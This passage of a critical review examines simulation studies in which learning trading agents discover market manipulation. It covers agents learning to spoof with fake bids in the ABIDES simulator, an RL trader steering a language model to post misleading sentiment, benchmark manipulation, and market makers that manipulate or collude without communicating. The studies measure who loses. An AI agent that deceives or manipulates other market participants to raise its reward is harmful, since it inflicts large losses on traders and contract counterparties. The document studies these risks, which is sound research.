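Byrd tested whether an agent could assemble a spoof itself in ABIDES, an open-source market simulator. The market contained 500 zero-intelligence traders, 500 value traders and 10 order-book traders. The value traders bought or sold when the market price differed from their private valuation. The order-book traders predicted short-term price movements from the orders waiting in the book, so they were the most likely to be fooled by a fake bid. Their delays in reaching the exchange ranged from 21 to 399 microseconds, while the experimental agent's delay was 33 nanoseconds,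 so it could react at least 600 times as quickly as any of them.

Before training an agent, Byrd used a hand-written spoofer to check that this market could be spoofed. The spoofer bought shares, kept fake bids slightly below the best price until it could sell the shares at a profit, and then cancelled the bids. Spoofing was profitable across the settings tested in 1,160 simulated trading days, some of which used an honest version of the trader instead. Smaller fake bids provoked less reaction from the order-book traders and earned less.

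The learning agent then took the spoofer's place. It saw its situation as answers to seven yes-or-no questions:

- Does it hold shares?
- Did it buy them at a favourable price?
- Could it buy now for less than a reasonable price, judged from prices it has observed?
- Would selling now reach its profit target?
- Would selling now exceed its maximum permitted loss?
- Does it have unfilled orders?
- Has the market moved since it posted them?

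These answers give at most 128 states. None of these states describes the volume imbalance or the behaviour of other traders, so the agent could not represent the traders it was misleading. It could only learn that posting a bid in certain states tended to be followed by a profitable sale.

Byrd trained two versions with different sets of actions.

| Action | Restricted agent | Unconstrained agent |
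|---|---|---|
| Buy a set quantity at once | Yes | Yes |
| Sell the whole holding | Yes | Yes |
| Do nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Post a bid slightly below the current price | No | Yes |
| Cancel all open orders | No | Yes |
| Cancel open bids and post new ones near the current price | No | Yes |

Suppose the unconstrained agent has just bought shares and can't yet sell them at its target profit. If it posts a large bid, the order-book traders expect the price to rise and start paying more. The agent can soon sell at its target, and Q-learning gradually credits part of the reward from that sale to the bid, even though nothing in the reward favoured orders that misled others.

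Byrd trained both agents for ten full market days and evaluated them for ten more. He ran the restricted agent's experiment ten times with each of five exploration methods. One method lost an average of $58 a day, while the other four earned between $382 and $482. He chose a version of Boltzmann exploration that earned $405, learned quickly and rarely had large losses. It lost money on only 5% of days, and the average loss on those days was $195. The unconstrained agent used the same method and training process.

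### Profits and losses

For comparison, Byrd wrote an honest policy and a spoofing policy that used the same states and actions as the learning agent. He also scored each trader with a detector, a neural network trained to recognise the hand-written spoofer's orders. A score near 1 means a sequence of orders closely resembles spoofing.

| Trader | Mean daily profit | Mean detector score |
|---|---|---|
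| Honest fixed policy | $517 | 0.000 |
| Restricted learning agent | $405 | 0.000 |
| Spoofing fixed policy | $48,627 | 0.842 |
| Unconstrained learning agent | $23,644 to $120,997, depending on bid size | 0.755, averaged over all bid sizes |

At four of the six bid sizes, the unconstrained agent also earned more than the original hand-written spoofer, which averaged $88,985. The next table compares the agent's mean daily profit with the combined result for each group of traders (Byrd's average for the group multiplied by the number of traders in it).

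| Bid size (shares) | Learning agent's gain | Loss of the 10 order-book traders | Gain of the 500 value traders | Gain of the 500 zero-intelligence traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | $0.02 million | $1.00 million | $0.23 million | $0.75 million |
| 1,000 | $0.10 million | $2.62 million | $0.61 million | $1.91 million |
| 1,250 | $0.12 million | $4.57 million | $0.94 million | $3.51 million |
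| 1,500 | $0.12 million | $5.02 million | $1.03 million | $3.87 million |
| 2,000 | $0.10 million | $5.67 million | $1.26 million | $4.31 million |
| 2,500 | $0.06 million | $7.02 million | $1.71 million | $5.26 million |

The gains and losses in every row cancel almost exactly, and most of the money went to traders who took no part in the spoofing. With bids of 2,500 shares, the learning agent received less than 1% of what the order-book traders lost, and its largest share at any bid size was only about 4%. Its profit is therefore a poor measure of the harm it caused. Speed gave the order-book traders some protection. The one nearest the exchange still made money when the bids were for 750 or 1,000 shares, while the nine slower ones lost heavily at every size.

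Byrd suggests that the slower traders benefited because the order-book traders could no longer exploit them. This explanation doesn't fit the zero-intelligence traders very well, because they were already making a small profit in the restricted agent's market, where nobody spoofed. The nine slower order-book traders in that market were losing an average of $1,776 each per day. A simpler explanation is that the order-book traders paid inflated prices to anyone who would sell to them.

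The spoofing agent also occasionally suffered losses that Byrd calls catastrophic, probably because some of its fake bids traded and left it holding shares it had to sell at a loss. Gu and colleagues later found evidence for this explanation. When they made a scripted spoofer revise its orders about every 167 time steps instead of every 50, more of its fake bids traded and it lost more money on them. Such trades might also explain why the learning agent's average profit fell once its bids exceeded 1,500 shares, even though the order-book traders' losses kept growing.

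### Did the agent really learn to spoof?

The restricted agent couldn't post limit orders at all, so the gap between $405 and $120,997 can't be attributed solely to the ability to cancel orders. The honest fixed policy also bought only at the market price and never posted a bid. So neither result shows what an honest trader could earn by using limit orders well.

It may be able to earn much more. When Byrd later trained agents to avoid behaviour the detector recognised, they still made around $20,000 a day. Either ordinary limit-order trading was far more profitable than the honest benchmarks suggest, or these agents were manipulating the market in ways the detector missed. In both cases, it would be wrong to attribute the whole gap to detectable spoofing.

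The set of actions also made spoofing easy to find. The agent could post limit orders to buy but not to sell, and Byrd capped its holding at a set number of shares, so a bid posted while it already held that many had little legitimate use. The agent also had a ready-made action for moving old bids, so it didn't have to learn how to keep a fake order in position. Random exploration was therefore likely to produce something close to a spoof quite soon. The search would have been much harder if the agent had been free to choose the type, price and size of every order.

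An agent without the spoofing actions may still manipulate the market in other ways. In *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, Mizuta (2020) allowed a program only to buy, sell or wait, much like the restricted agent. The program learned to push up the price with real purchases and then sell. Byrd's detector covered only spoofing, so the restricted agent's score of zero does not rule out other kinds of manipulation, although its small profit makes a large pump-and-dump unlikely.

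Each of the slower order-book traders lost between $119,000 and $757,000 a day on average and kept using the same rule. A real firm would have switched off its algorithm or stopped relying on the order book. The equilibria that Wang and Wellman found don't show how much this failure to adapt matters, because their spoofer did far less damage. Few traders would keep using a signal that cost them half a million dollars a day, even if they might tolerate one that occasionally misled them.

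Byrd also states that "spoofing" in this experiment means a high detector score. The detector learned from the hand-written spoofer in the same simulated market. Its final version used only whether each message placed or cancelled an order and whether the order was to buy or sell, not the order's size or price. A score of 0.755 therefore means that the agent's messages usually resembled the hand-written spoofer's, which isn't enough by itself to show that other traders were misled, let alone that the agent intended to mislead them.

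The other traders' losses are better evidence. Only the order-book traders used waiting orders to predict prices, and they lost enormous sums when the learning agent was free to post and cancel bids but little when it wasn't. These losses and the detector scores make a false signal the most plausible source of much of the profit. A more direct test, which Byrd didn't report, would hide the agent's bids from the order-book traders and leave everything else unchanged. If the profit disappeared, the false signal must have produced it.

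The experiment is therefore good evidence that an agent rewarded only for profit can learn to spoof by combining ordinary actions. It is much weaker evidence of how often this would happen or how much a spoofer could earn, because the market made spoofing exceptionally profitable and the actions available to the agent made the strategy easy to find.

### Deep reinforcement learning and later tests

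The original agent used a table of values. Warlick (2024), in *From Single to Multi-Agent AI Traders*, replaced the table with a deep Q-network, a neural network that can take continuous quantities such as prices as inputs. Byrd supervised the project, which used the same simulator. The new agent again learned to spoof when it could place and cancel limit orders. One agent trained for 45 market days and remained profitable over five days of testing.

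But the deep Q-network often learned to profit without spoofing. Warlick suggests that it was better at inferring hidden patterns in the market, such as the market maker's behaviour. If so, a more capable learner may have more honest ways to make money, and whether it spoofs will depend on which strategy it finds in training. The short project summary doesn't give the proportion of runs that ended in spoofing, which is needed to judge this.

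Warlick also let several deep Q-network traders share information about their trades before the orders reached the exchange. The traders could remain profitable, and checking every possible group of traders for joint spoofing quickly became impractical.

Gu and colleagues used a different deep RL method, proximal policy optimisation, in a market with 12 zero-intelligence traders, 12 traders who learned from the order book, and a market maker. Their agent had less to learn, because it automatically posted a fake bid for 200 units and an offer to sell one unit every time it arrived. It learned only how far above the asset's estimated value to set the selling price.

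After 2,500 training simulations, this agent made a profit in all nine versions of the market. It earned much less when the market maker kept many orders close to the asset's value, because those orders competed with the spoofer's offer and counteracted the false signal. In a search over fixed selling prices, the best mark-up was 10 ticks in the most liquid market and 140 in the least liquid. In the most liquid markets, the fake bid barely raised the price.

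It is unclear how much the fake bid added to these profits, because the study didn't include a version of the agent that sold without it. In the similar market from 2017, a patient trader made nearly as much money honestly. The results are more useful as evidence of how market conditions affect the incentive to spoof. A learning spoofer has less to gain where genuine orders are plentiful, so the reward in a thinly traded market may overstate the incentive elsewhere.

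*The Agentic Regulator* (2025), a review co-written by Byrd, concludes from this research that "agentic spoofing, inadvertent or otherwise, arises often". That claim is stronger than the experiments justify. In several of them, the researchers programmed the spoofing themselves. The two in which an agent assembled the strategy from more basic actions used the same simulator and came from the same research group. No one seems to have independently replicated the unconstrained agent with different victims and a broader set of actions.

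*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested parts of the argument by placing scripted orders in another ABIDES market, populated by noise traders, value traders, momentum traders and market makers. Orders displayed near the best price moved the market in the expected direction, but larger displays did not move it further. Much of the effect may have come from those orders absorbing real trades rather than from traders reading the order book and being misled.

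In a separate test, Nandi and colleagues had a scripted agent trade on the opposite side from its displayed orders. They detected no profit, although the results were too noisy to rule out a small one. Spoofing made tens of thousands of dollars a day in Byrd's market, which suggests that the mix of traders matters a great deal. It can be extremely profitable when ten fast traders rely on the order book, but a learning agent may gain almost nothing from it with a different mix of traders in the same simulator.

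The same researchers used their own simulator to give language models legitimate trading tasks. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 traded in 1,680 sessions, either buying a set quantity or acting as market makers, and in many of the sessions prices responded to displayed orders. No session triggered a spoofing alert, and the only alerts were for orders that traded against the model's own quotes. This is mildly reassuring about giving such models honest tasks, but it isn't a failed replication of learned spoofing, because the models made only about a dozen decisions per session and weren't trained on their profits, so they couldn't learn the strategy by trial and error.

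Another 2026 study, *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, does report a manipulative strategy that was not programmed, but the agent moved prices rather than posting fake orders.

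## Learning to move prices with real trades, benchmarks and social media posts

Buying an asset pushes its price up, and selling it pushes the price back down. If the two effects are equal, a trader who buys and then sells does both at the same average price, and makes no profit to cover the costs of trading. To profit from moving a price with real trades, a manipulator needs some other advantage. Its sales might move the price less than its purchases did, or other traders might buy because the price is rising. It might also hold a separate contract that pays according to the price, or use words to persuade others to trade. Researchers have given learning agents each of these opportunities in simulations.

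### Dynamic arbitrage

*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) takes its central definition from a 2004 paper by Huberman and Stanzl. A market allows dynamic arbitrage if at least one round trip, a series of trades that starts and ends with no holding, has a positive expected cash flow. Arbitrage usually means a profit without risk, but here only the average has to be positive, so any single round trip can lose money. The profit has to come from the effect of the trader's own orders on the price, not from a forecast, but the definition doesn't require anyone to be misled.

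Their model has one asset and 21 trading steps. If the agent trades a quantity v (positive for a purchase, negative for a sale), the market price changes like this:

new price = old price + θ × sign(v) × |v|^δ + noise

The price the agent itself pays or receives is

old price + κ × v

Here θ and δ determine the permanent impact, and κ determines the temporary impact. The researchers set θ = 0.0001, κ = 0.0003 and δ = 0.1.

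With the exponent δ at 0.1, ten purchases of one unit move the price ten times as far as one such purchase, but a single purchase of ten units moves it only 1.26 times as far. The agent can therefore buy in small pieces, which raises the price a lot, and sell in one large piece, which lowers it very little. If δ were 1, a single purchase of ten units would move the price exactly as far as ten purchases of one unit, and with these values of θ and κ every round trip would lose money on average.

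Tsaknaki and colleagues derive the best plan that uses only two speeds, one for buying and one for selling. Take the case in which the agent buys v units at each of 20 steps and sells all 20v units at the last. Each purchase raises the price by θ × v^δ. The first purchase takes place before any rise, the second after one and the twentieth after 19, which adds up to 190 rises. All 20 lots are worth 20 rises each when the agent sells, or 400 in total, so it gains the difference of 210. Temporary impact costs κv² on every purchase and κ(20v)² on the sale. Together:

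expected gain = 210θ × v^1.1 − 420κ × v² = 0.021 × v^1.1 − 0.126 × v²

This is highest at

v = [(1.1 × 0.021) / (2 × 0.126)]^(1/0.9) ≈ 0.070

At that speed, the agent buys 1.41 units at an average of 0.00075 above the starting price and sells them at 0.00111 above it, for an expected gain of about 0.0005. Other two-speed plans earn more. By the same formula, buying over 18 steps and selling over three earns about 0.0010, because splitting the sale into three parts reduces its temporary impact.

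The example also shows a weakness of the model. The purchases raise the price by 0.00153 and the sale lowers it by only 0.00010, so nearly all of the rise remains after the agent has left. The agent could repeat the round trip and keep raising the price indefinitely. In a real market, traders who thought the asset overpriced would sell. Tsaknaki and colleagues justify the concave shape with studies of how far individual trades move prices immediately, but their model depends on the concave effect being permanent. It also depends on the curve being steep. With δ at 0.5 and everything else unchanged, the best two-speed plan earns about 0.00006, roughly a twentieth as much.

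### An agent trained on 500 episodes

The researchers then asked whether an RL agent could find such a strategy without knowing the formulas. They used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which suits actions that can take any value in a range. One neural network, the actor, chooses how much to trade. A second, the critic, estimates the long-run reward of that choice, as the table does in Q-learning. Training shifts the actor towards choices that the critic estimates will earn more. The agent observed only its holding, the time step and the price. It could trade up to 15 units at a step and trained for 500 episodes of 21 steps each.

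It was compared with a trader who knew the correct formulas but had to estimate θ, κ and δ from either 500 or 5,000 past large orders executed at a steady pace. This trader then used a numerical optimiser to plan the best round trip. Two further benchmark strategies used the true values. The next table gives each method's average result in 1,000 new simulations, in units of 0.0001. The columns differ in volatility, the size of the random price changes at each step.

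| Method | Volatility 0.0168 | Volatility 0.003 | Volatility 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best two-speed plan, true values | 32 | 14 | 13* |
| Numerical optimum, true values | 48 | 25 | 23* |
| Optimum, values estimated from 500 orders | −5,942 | −2,562 | −1,071 |
| Optimum, values estimated from 5,000 orders | −4,082 | 1 | 13 |
| RL agent, 500 episodes | 11 | 5* | 5* |

An asterisk marks an average significantly above zero at the 5% level. The two rows with estimated values have no asterisks because each reports the mean of 100 repetitions of the whole procedure, and a single asterisk would not describe them all.

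Estimation went badly because noise hid the shape of the impact. At the middle volatility, the estimate of δ from 500 orders averaged 0.79 when the true value was 0.1, and the resulting plans lost heavily. With 5,000 orders, the trader roughly broke even. The profit differed significantly from zero in only 5% of the repetitions, about what chance would produce, although Tsaknaki and colleagues count the result as a significant profit. The RL agent avoided this problem because it did not estimate the formulas.

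The agent's result at the middle volatility was statistically significant, but this was because it traded less, so its results varied less. It earned about a third as much as the two-speed plan and a fifth as much as the numerical optimum. The comparison is also uneven, since the researchers averaged the estimation method over 100 data sets, good and bad, but reported only one set of test results for the RL agent.

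At the highest volatility, no method made a significant profit. The researchers derived that level from Microsoft shares by scaling the stock's daily volatility in April 2018, 2.6%, to 0.39 days, their figure for the average length of a large order. The model applies the resulting volatility at each of the 21 steps in an order instead of spreading it over them, which makes the total noise about 4.6 times too large. Spread over the steps, Microsoft's volatility would be about 0.0037, much closer to the middle column, so the lack of profit at the highest level does not show that real markets are too noisy for the strategy.

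With the RL agent's risk and an expected gain of 0.0005, a trader would need about 29,000 round trips at a volatility of 0.0168 before the profit could be distinguished from noise. At a volatility of 0.0037, the trader would need about 1,400.

### Did the agent learn from its profits?

The paper concludes that the agent discovered manipulation for itself. The published reward formula makes this hard to judge. The cash flow from a trade in the model is

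−(old price × v) − κ × v²

because buying costs money. The reward that the paper gives for training is

new price × v − κ × v²

The first term has the opposite sign, so a purchase counts as income. Tsaknaki and colleagues point out that this formula favours buying at every step. The agent learned to do so for the first 20 steps. When they reversed the sign, it learned to sell first, so the formula determined the direction of its trades. The agent also didn't have to discover the other half of the manipulation, because the round-trip rule forced it to close its position at the last step.

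That left only the trading speed for the agent to learn. In this market, an agent that trades steadily in one direction for 20 steps and then reverses those trades in a single step makes money on average at any speed below about 0.14 units a step. The agent could trade up to 15 units a step, so finding that range was an achievement, but the reward formula printed in the paper doesn't explain how it did so. The researchers calculate that the formula is highest when the speed, v, equals the price divided by 2κ. At a price of 1, that is 1,667 units a step, so the agent should have traded at its limit and lost heavily. The spread of its test results implies that it bought only about 0.05 units a step. The program may have used a rescaled price or a different formula from the printed one.

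The spread is also almost exactly proportional to the volatility, which suggests that the agent followed nearly the same policy in all three markets. An agent learning from its profits should have had trouble in the noisiest market, where 500 episodes contain almost no information about whether the strategy is profitable. A policy that barely depends on the noise seems more likely to come from the reward formula and the trading cost, which were the same in all three markets.

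The runs with the reversed sign are better evidence, because their reward is close to the true cash flow. It differs only in valuing each trade at the price after the trade's own impact. The agent again traded slowly in one direction before the forced reversal, and in this model selling first is just as profitable as buying first. However, Tsaknaki and colleagues report no test profits for those runs. The experiment shows that a trained network can learn a profitable manipulative policy, but not whether it learned the policy because it was profitable. Training the same agent on the exact cash flow, and letting it choose when to close its position, would answer that question.

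### Traders who follow the price

In the model above, a formula moves the price and no trader is deceived. The mechanism was more familiar in Mizuta's 2020 experiment, where a program could only buy, sell or wait. According to Tsaknaki and colleagues' summary, a pump-and-dump emerged through feedback with trend followers, who buy when the price has been rising and sell when it has been falling. The program's purchases started a rise, the trend followers extended it, and the program could sell to them at a higher price.

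Mizuta's program learned with a genetic algorithm. This method starts with many candidate strategies, scores each one, keeps the most successful and produces new candidates by combining and randomly altering them. It scores a strategy by its overall result, so it doesn't need to estimate the value of each action. That suits a pump-and-dump, in which the early purchases look unprofitable until the final sale.

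The restricted agent in Byrd's spoofing study could also do little besides buy, sell and wait, yet it earned only about $405 a day. Its market had no trend followers, and half of the other traders traded on their own valuation of the asset, so they would have sold into an artificial rise instead of joining it. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but the contrast fits the idea that a pump-and-dump needs late buyers. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes a related result in which several learning algorithms amplified price movements and profited from traders who followed the price.

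### Moving a benchmark

A benchmark manipulator doesn't need to sell at a better price than it paid, because gains on its outside contract can cover the loss. The best-known benchmark scandal concerned LIBOR, an interest rate used in more than $300 trillion of loans. Banks reported the data for LIBOR themselves, so they could influence it without trading. Regulators and others then pushed for benchmarks calculated from real transactions, so a manipulator would have to trade to move them.

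Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2019), in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, simulated such a benchmark. Ten background traders and one manipulator traded a single asset through a limit order book for 10,000 time steps. The asset's value fluctuated around 100,000, and each trader also had private reasons to hold more or less of it. The benchmark was the volume-weighted average price of all the trades, which equaled their simple average because every order was for one unit.

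The background traders were zero-intelligence traders with no stake in the benchmark. The manipulator traded in much the same way, but it also had an outside holding worth 40 times the benchmark, either positive or negative. This was four times the largest position it could take in the market. When the holding was positive, a higher benchmark was profitable, so the manipulator added a fixed amount to the price of every order. It would then buy units for more than its own estimate of their value and sell them only at higher prices. The fixed amount could be 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000.

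Overpaying to raise the benchmark is worthwhile by itself only if the outside holding exceeds the number of units in the average. Suppose the manipulator has an outside holding of 40 units, 100 one-unit trades enter the average, and the manipulator overpays by 100 in one of them. The average rises by 1 and the holding gains 40, so the manipulator is 60 worse off. With only 20 trades in the average, the same overpayment would raise it by 5 and the holding would gain 200, leaving the manipulator 100 better off. A smaller holding can be enough if the manipulator's orders also raise the prices that other people pay, or if the manipulator gains from holding out for higher prices when it sells.

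The researchers looked for equilibria among the available strategies, running at least 50,000 simulations for each combination of strategies they examined. They tested three markets that differed in how much the asset's value fluctuated and how accurately traders could observe it. The manipulator pushed up in some cases and down in others. Every setting had an equilibrium in which the manipulator shifted its prices by 2,500, or 2.5% of the asset's average value. Shifting them by 5,000, which was also an option, presumably lost more on bad trades than it added to the payout.

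| Who | Effect of the manipulation |
|---|---|
| Manipulator, from trading | Earns less |
| Manipulator, from its outside holding | Gains more than it gives up in trading |
| Background traders | Gain, but by less than the manipulator gives up in trading |
| Other party to the outside contract | Loses whatever the manipulator gains on it |

The background traders gained because the manipulator bought from them at high prices or sold to them at low ones, so they had no reason to avoid or report the manipulator. They gained less than the manipulator gave up, because some units ended up with traders who had less use for them. The manipulation made the group as a whole poorer once the other party to the contract is counted. It could also hurt people who rely on the benchmark without trading the asset, such as a borrower whose interest rate follows the benchmark. Shearer and colleagues argue that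 benchmark providers bear little of this harm, so regulators have to take an interest in how benchmarks are calculated.

The manipulator in that study followed a script. Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, also used deep RL to generate manipulation strategies, again with zero-intelligence traders on the other side, and report the same pattern. The manipulator gave up trading profit but gained significantly more from the benchmark. Counting that gain, the traders in the market were jointly better off. The cost again fell on anyone invested in the opposite side of the benchmark.

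Learning to accept a loss in the market is difficult because the benefit arrives only after trading has ended. But the agent doesn't have to find a gullible trader or predict how anyone will react, because the benchmark's formula guarantees that its trades will count.

### Writing posts that other traders read

A language model can easily write the false publicity that often accompanies a pump-and-dump. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) connected a language model to a reinforcement learning trader. About every 30 seconds, the trader chose two numbers. The first set how many shares to buy or sell, within a limit of 1,000 shares held or owed. The second, between −1 and 1, set the mood of a social media post about the stock, which the language model wrote.

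The program turned the RL trader's second number into words such as "extremely negative" and passed them, with recent orders from the exchange, to Llama 3.2, a small language model from Meta. Llama then wrote a post in the voice of an opinionated stock analyst. The trader was not instructed to mislead anyone and had no information about what either number meant. Its reward was the percentage change in the value of its portfolio. The language model didn't learn from the profits.

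Byrd replayed real Nasdaq orders from five days, for eight stocks and one exchange-traded fund, through a simulated exchange where the agents could also trade. He kept the social media feed offline to avoid committing securities fraud. The language model Llama had written more than 500,000 posts for the feed in advance, based on the same orders and attributed to imaginary analysts and day traders.

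The intended victim was a simple program that traded on the sentiment of social media posts. About once a minute, it took a random sample of recent posts and used a second language model to label each one positive, neutral or negative. It weighted the labels by the model's confidence and traded in the direction of the label with the most weight. Some of the posts it read could now come from the RL trader.

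Averaging Byrd's results over the nine securities gives these profits for a one-hour session:

| Set-up | RL trader | Sentiment trader |
|---|---|---|
| Each trading without the other | $518 | $11 |
| Both trading, no posts from the RL trader | $533 | −$17 |
| Both trading, with posts from the RL trader | $803 | −$20 |

The ability to post raised the RL trader's profit by about 50%. Its average profit increased for seven of the nine securities and its median profit for eight. Byrd concludes that the RL trader learned to control the mood of its posts so that the sentiment trader would trade in a direction that helped the RL trader.

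The profits only weakly support that explanation. The RL trader gained $270 more per session, while the sentiment trader lost less than $3 more. Nearly all of the extra money must have come from elsewhere, presumably from the replayed orders, whose owners could not react. That is an odd result for a scheme aimed at one trader, though it is possible, because a small victim can move a price that then matters to a larger trader.

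The difference of $270 could also be due to chance. Byrd ran 180 trials of each set-up with both traders, and the results varied by thousands of dollars. If those trials were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about $200. A comparison matched by stock and day might be more precise, but Byrd doesn't report one. The averages were unstable even without posts. When the sentiment trader joined the market, the RL trader's average profit rose from $164 to $826 in Tesla shares and fell from $837 to $437 in AMD shares.

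Byrd measured the interaction on the same hour of data the RL trader had trained on. When the RL trader traded without the sentiment trader in a later period of the same day, its average profit was only about $20. Much of what it learned was therefore specific to the training hour, and the same may be true of its posts.

The claim would be much easier to assess if we knew whether the RL trader tended to post positive messages when it held shares and negative ones when it owed them. It would also help to know how many of the posts in the sentiment trader's sample came from the RL trader, which posted about twice a minute to a feed built from 100 sampled orders a minute. Testing a version of the RL trader that chose the sentiment of its posts at random would separate the effect of choosing the message from the effect of adding more posts.

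The posts were persuasive but unreliable. One announced that Apple was about to have "a MAJOR MOONSHOT", and another accused other traders of a pump-and-dump and invented a sale of 10,000 shares. The false claims would not have changed the sentiment trader's behavior, because it responded only to the posts' mood and never learned to discount an unreliable source. Byrd suggests replacing it with a second learning agent, which could stop using the feed once the posts became too misleading.

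### What the markets had to contain

Each of the four environments responded to the agent's actions in a different way.

| Route | What responded to the agent | What the developer provided |
|---|---|---|
| Round trip | A formula with concave permanent impact | A forced reversal at the last step |
| Pump-and-dump | Trend followers | Ordinary buying and selling |
| Benchmark | The average of all trade prices | An outside holding tied to that average |
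| Social media posts | A trader that believed the feed | A control for the mood of each post |

Mizuta's program had the least help with its actions, but it needed other traders to keep buying after it started a price rise. Real markets have trend followers and people who trade on social media posts, but those who lose money by doing so can change their strategy. Any trader who noticed concave permanent impact could try to exploit it, and if enough traders tried, they would probably change how prices respond.

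A benchmark contract binds the other party to the published price, even if the trades behind it look strange. Benchmark manipulation therefore depends less than the other routes on simulated traders who fail to adapt. It does depend on what the developer counts as profit. An agent rewarded only for its trading results gains nothing by buying at a loss, but it can gain if the firm rewards it for the profit of a whole trading desk, including contracts tied to the same price.

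## When several learning traders share a market

In nearly all the experiments so far, one trader learned while the others followed fixed rules. When several traders learn at once, each one's environment keeps changing. An order that made money last week may lose money this week because a competitor has changed its policy, and the learner can't tell that change from bad luck. Each trader's random exploration also adds noise to the others' results. Q-learning's convergence proof assumes a stable environment, so it doesn't apply here. Several manipulators might therefore spoil one another's schemes, but they might also help one another.

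### Two market makers in one order book

Cartea and colleagues added a second market maker to their model of spoofing. One was cautious about holding inventory (α = $0.0001) and the other was more tolerant (α = $0.00001). Each could see its own inventory and whether the book was sell-heavy, neutral or buy-heavy, but not the other's inventory. A large order from either tilted the book. Two on the same side had the same effect as one, and two on opposite sides cancelled out, so the book moved at its usual rates. The model left out competition for trades, although in a real queue one market maker's sale often takes the place of the other's.

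They compared three arrangements:

- **Alone:** each market maker followed the best policy for a market without the other.
- **Offline:** both followed those same policies in one market, with no further learning.
- **Online:** both started from those policies and kept learning by Q-learning in the shared market, until neither policy had changed for 100,000 steps.

Each arrangement ran 10,000 times from each of three starting positions, with 50 steps per run. The market makers started with both holding nothing, both holding four units, or the cautious one holding four and the tolerant one owing four.

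The published columns appear to be out of order in the figures for the market makers trading alone. For Amazon at one-second steps, for example, the cautious market maker has 14.78 and 18.52 manipulative sequences from the same starting position under the printed headings, but 14.92 and 14.78 if the row is grouped by trader. The offline and online rows seem to follow the printed headings.

With that correction, these are the average numbers of manipulative sequences in Cisco shares at half-second steps:

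| Starting position | Market maker | Alone | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold nothing | Cautious | 37.3 | 40.9 | 32.6 |
| | Tolerant | 40.3 | 41.0 | 39.8 |
| Both hold four units | Cautious | 9.5 | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| | Tolerant | 7.7 | 8.7 | 14.9 |
| One holds four, one owes four | Cautious | 9.6 | 21.1 | 0.0 |
| | Tolerant | 7.9 | 19.7 | 14.5 |

A market maker can complete more than 25 sequences in 50 steps because a large sell order can end one sequence and begin the next.

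The most striking increase came offline, when the two market makers started with opposite positions, probably because they took turns. When the book is sell-heavy, the market maker with units to sell posts a large buy order. This makes the book buy-heavy, so it can sell, but the other market maker, which needs to buy, then posts a large sell order and tilts the book back. Each undoes the other's false signal, which gives the other a reason to send a new one. Consistent with this, exactly one of the two posted a large order in 41 of the 50 steps. When both held four units, they usually posted the same kind of order at the same time, so the second large order added nothing.

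The comparison covers 18 cases, which combine two stocks, three step lengths and three starting positions. In every case, the two market makers completed more manipulative sequences together than alone when offline, and fewer when online. No difference exceeds 2% for Amazon at five-second steps, but the offline increase for Cisco with opposite starting positions is more than 130%.

Cartea and colleagues instead report that offline training reduced spoofing when both market makers started with the same inventory. They call this result mis-coordination, which their 2024 slides define as sending large opposing orders that cancel each other out. The reduction disappears once the columns are in the corrected order. Cartea and colleagues also found such clashes in less than 2% of the cases where the market makers used large orders from equal inventories.

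### What coordination means without communication

In the offline experiment, coordination is little more than coincidence. Both policies respond to the same order book, and one happens to create conditions that suit the other, but neither takes the other market maker into account.

In the online experiment, each market maker could adapt to the other's effects. When they traded Cisco at half-second steps with inventories of four units, the cautious market maker stopped manipulating, while the tolerant one manipulated almost twice as often as it had alone. The paper describes this as one riding on the other's sequences. If the tolerant market maker will unbalance the order book anyway, the cautious one can wait and trade on the result without risking a fill on a large order of its own. Neither needs to know that the other exists, because each affects the other through the order book and Q-learning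 adjusts the value of each action accordingly.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The researchers counted manipulative sequences but didn't report what either trader earned, so it's unclear whether the cautious market maker gained from the arrangement. They also didn't run a comparison with a single market maker that kept learning online. Q-learning with random exploration and a fixed learning rate can settle on a worse policy than the one it started from, which may explain some of the fall in manipulation.

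### Learning to trade less

Market makers can also cooperate by competing less. A 1994 study by Christie and Schultz found that Nasdaq market makers avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of 100 actively traded securities. Without odd eighths, the spread could not be narrower than a quarter of a dollar. *Cooperation between Independent Market Makers* (2022) showed that separate Q-learning programs could learn to cooperate in a simplified dealer market. The payoffs formed a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is each player's best choice as long as the other cooperates too, so the programs didn't need to learn threats to sustain cooperation.

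This is collusion, not manipulation. Colluding traders hold back from competing with one another, which lets all of them earn more. Collusion takes at least two traders, while one trader can manipulate a market alone. Colluders also don't need to send misleading orders.

Collusion is harder to sustain when each trader could gain by breaking away. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated such a case in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. In their market, a few speculators receive private information about an asset's value. They trade alongside a market maker, long-term investors who don't respond to the information, and noise traders, whose orders are unrelated to the value. The more the speculators trade on their information, the closer the price moves to the true value, and the less they earn on each share.

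Suppose two speculators know that a share is worth $1.20 more than its current price. Every 100 shares they buy together raise the price by one cent, and everyone pays the final price. (In the actual model, the market maker can adjust the size of this response, but a fixed one keeps the arithmetic simple.)

| | Shares bought | Price rise | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each does what is best for itself | 4,000 each | $0.80 | $1,600 each |
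| Both hold back | 3,000 each | $0.60 | $1,800 each |
| One breaks away | 4,500 and 3,000 | $0.75 | $2,025 and $1,350 |

Holding back earns each speculator an extra $200 at other people's expense, because the price now reflects only half of the good news instead of two thirds. But a speculator who expects the other to buy 3,000 shares can earn another $225 by buying 4,500, so the arrangement fails if they trade for only one round.

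### Threats and learning errors

In Dou and colleagues' repeated version, each speculator aims to maximise its present profit plus ρ times the expected value of its later profits. Suppose a speculator that stops holding back earns $225 more now but $200 less in every later round, because both then compete forever. Holding back is then the better choice if ρ is above about 0.53.

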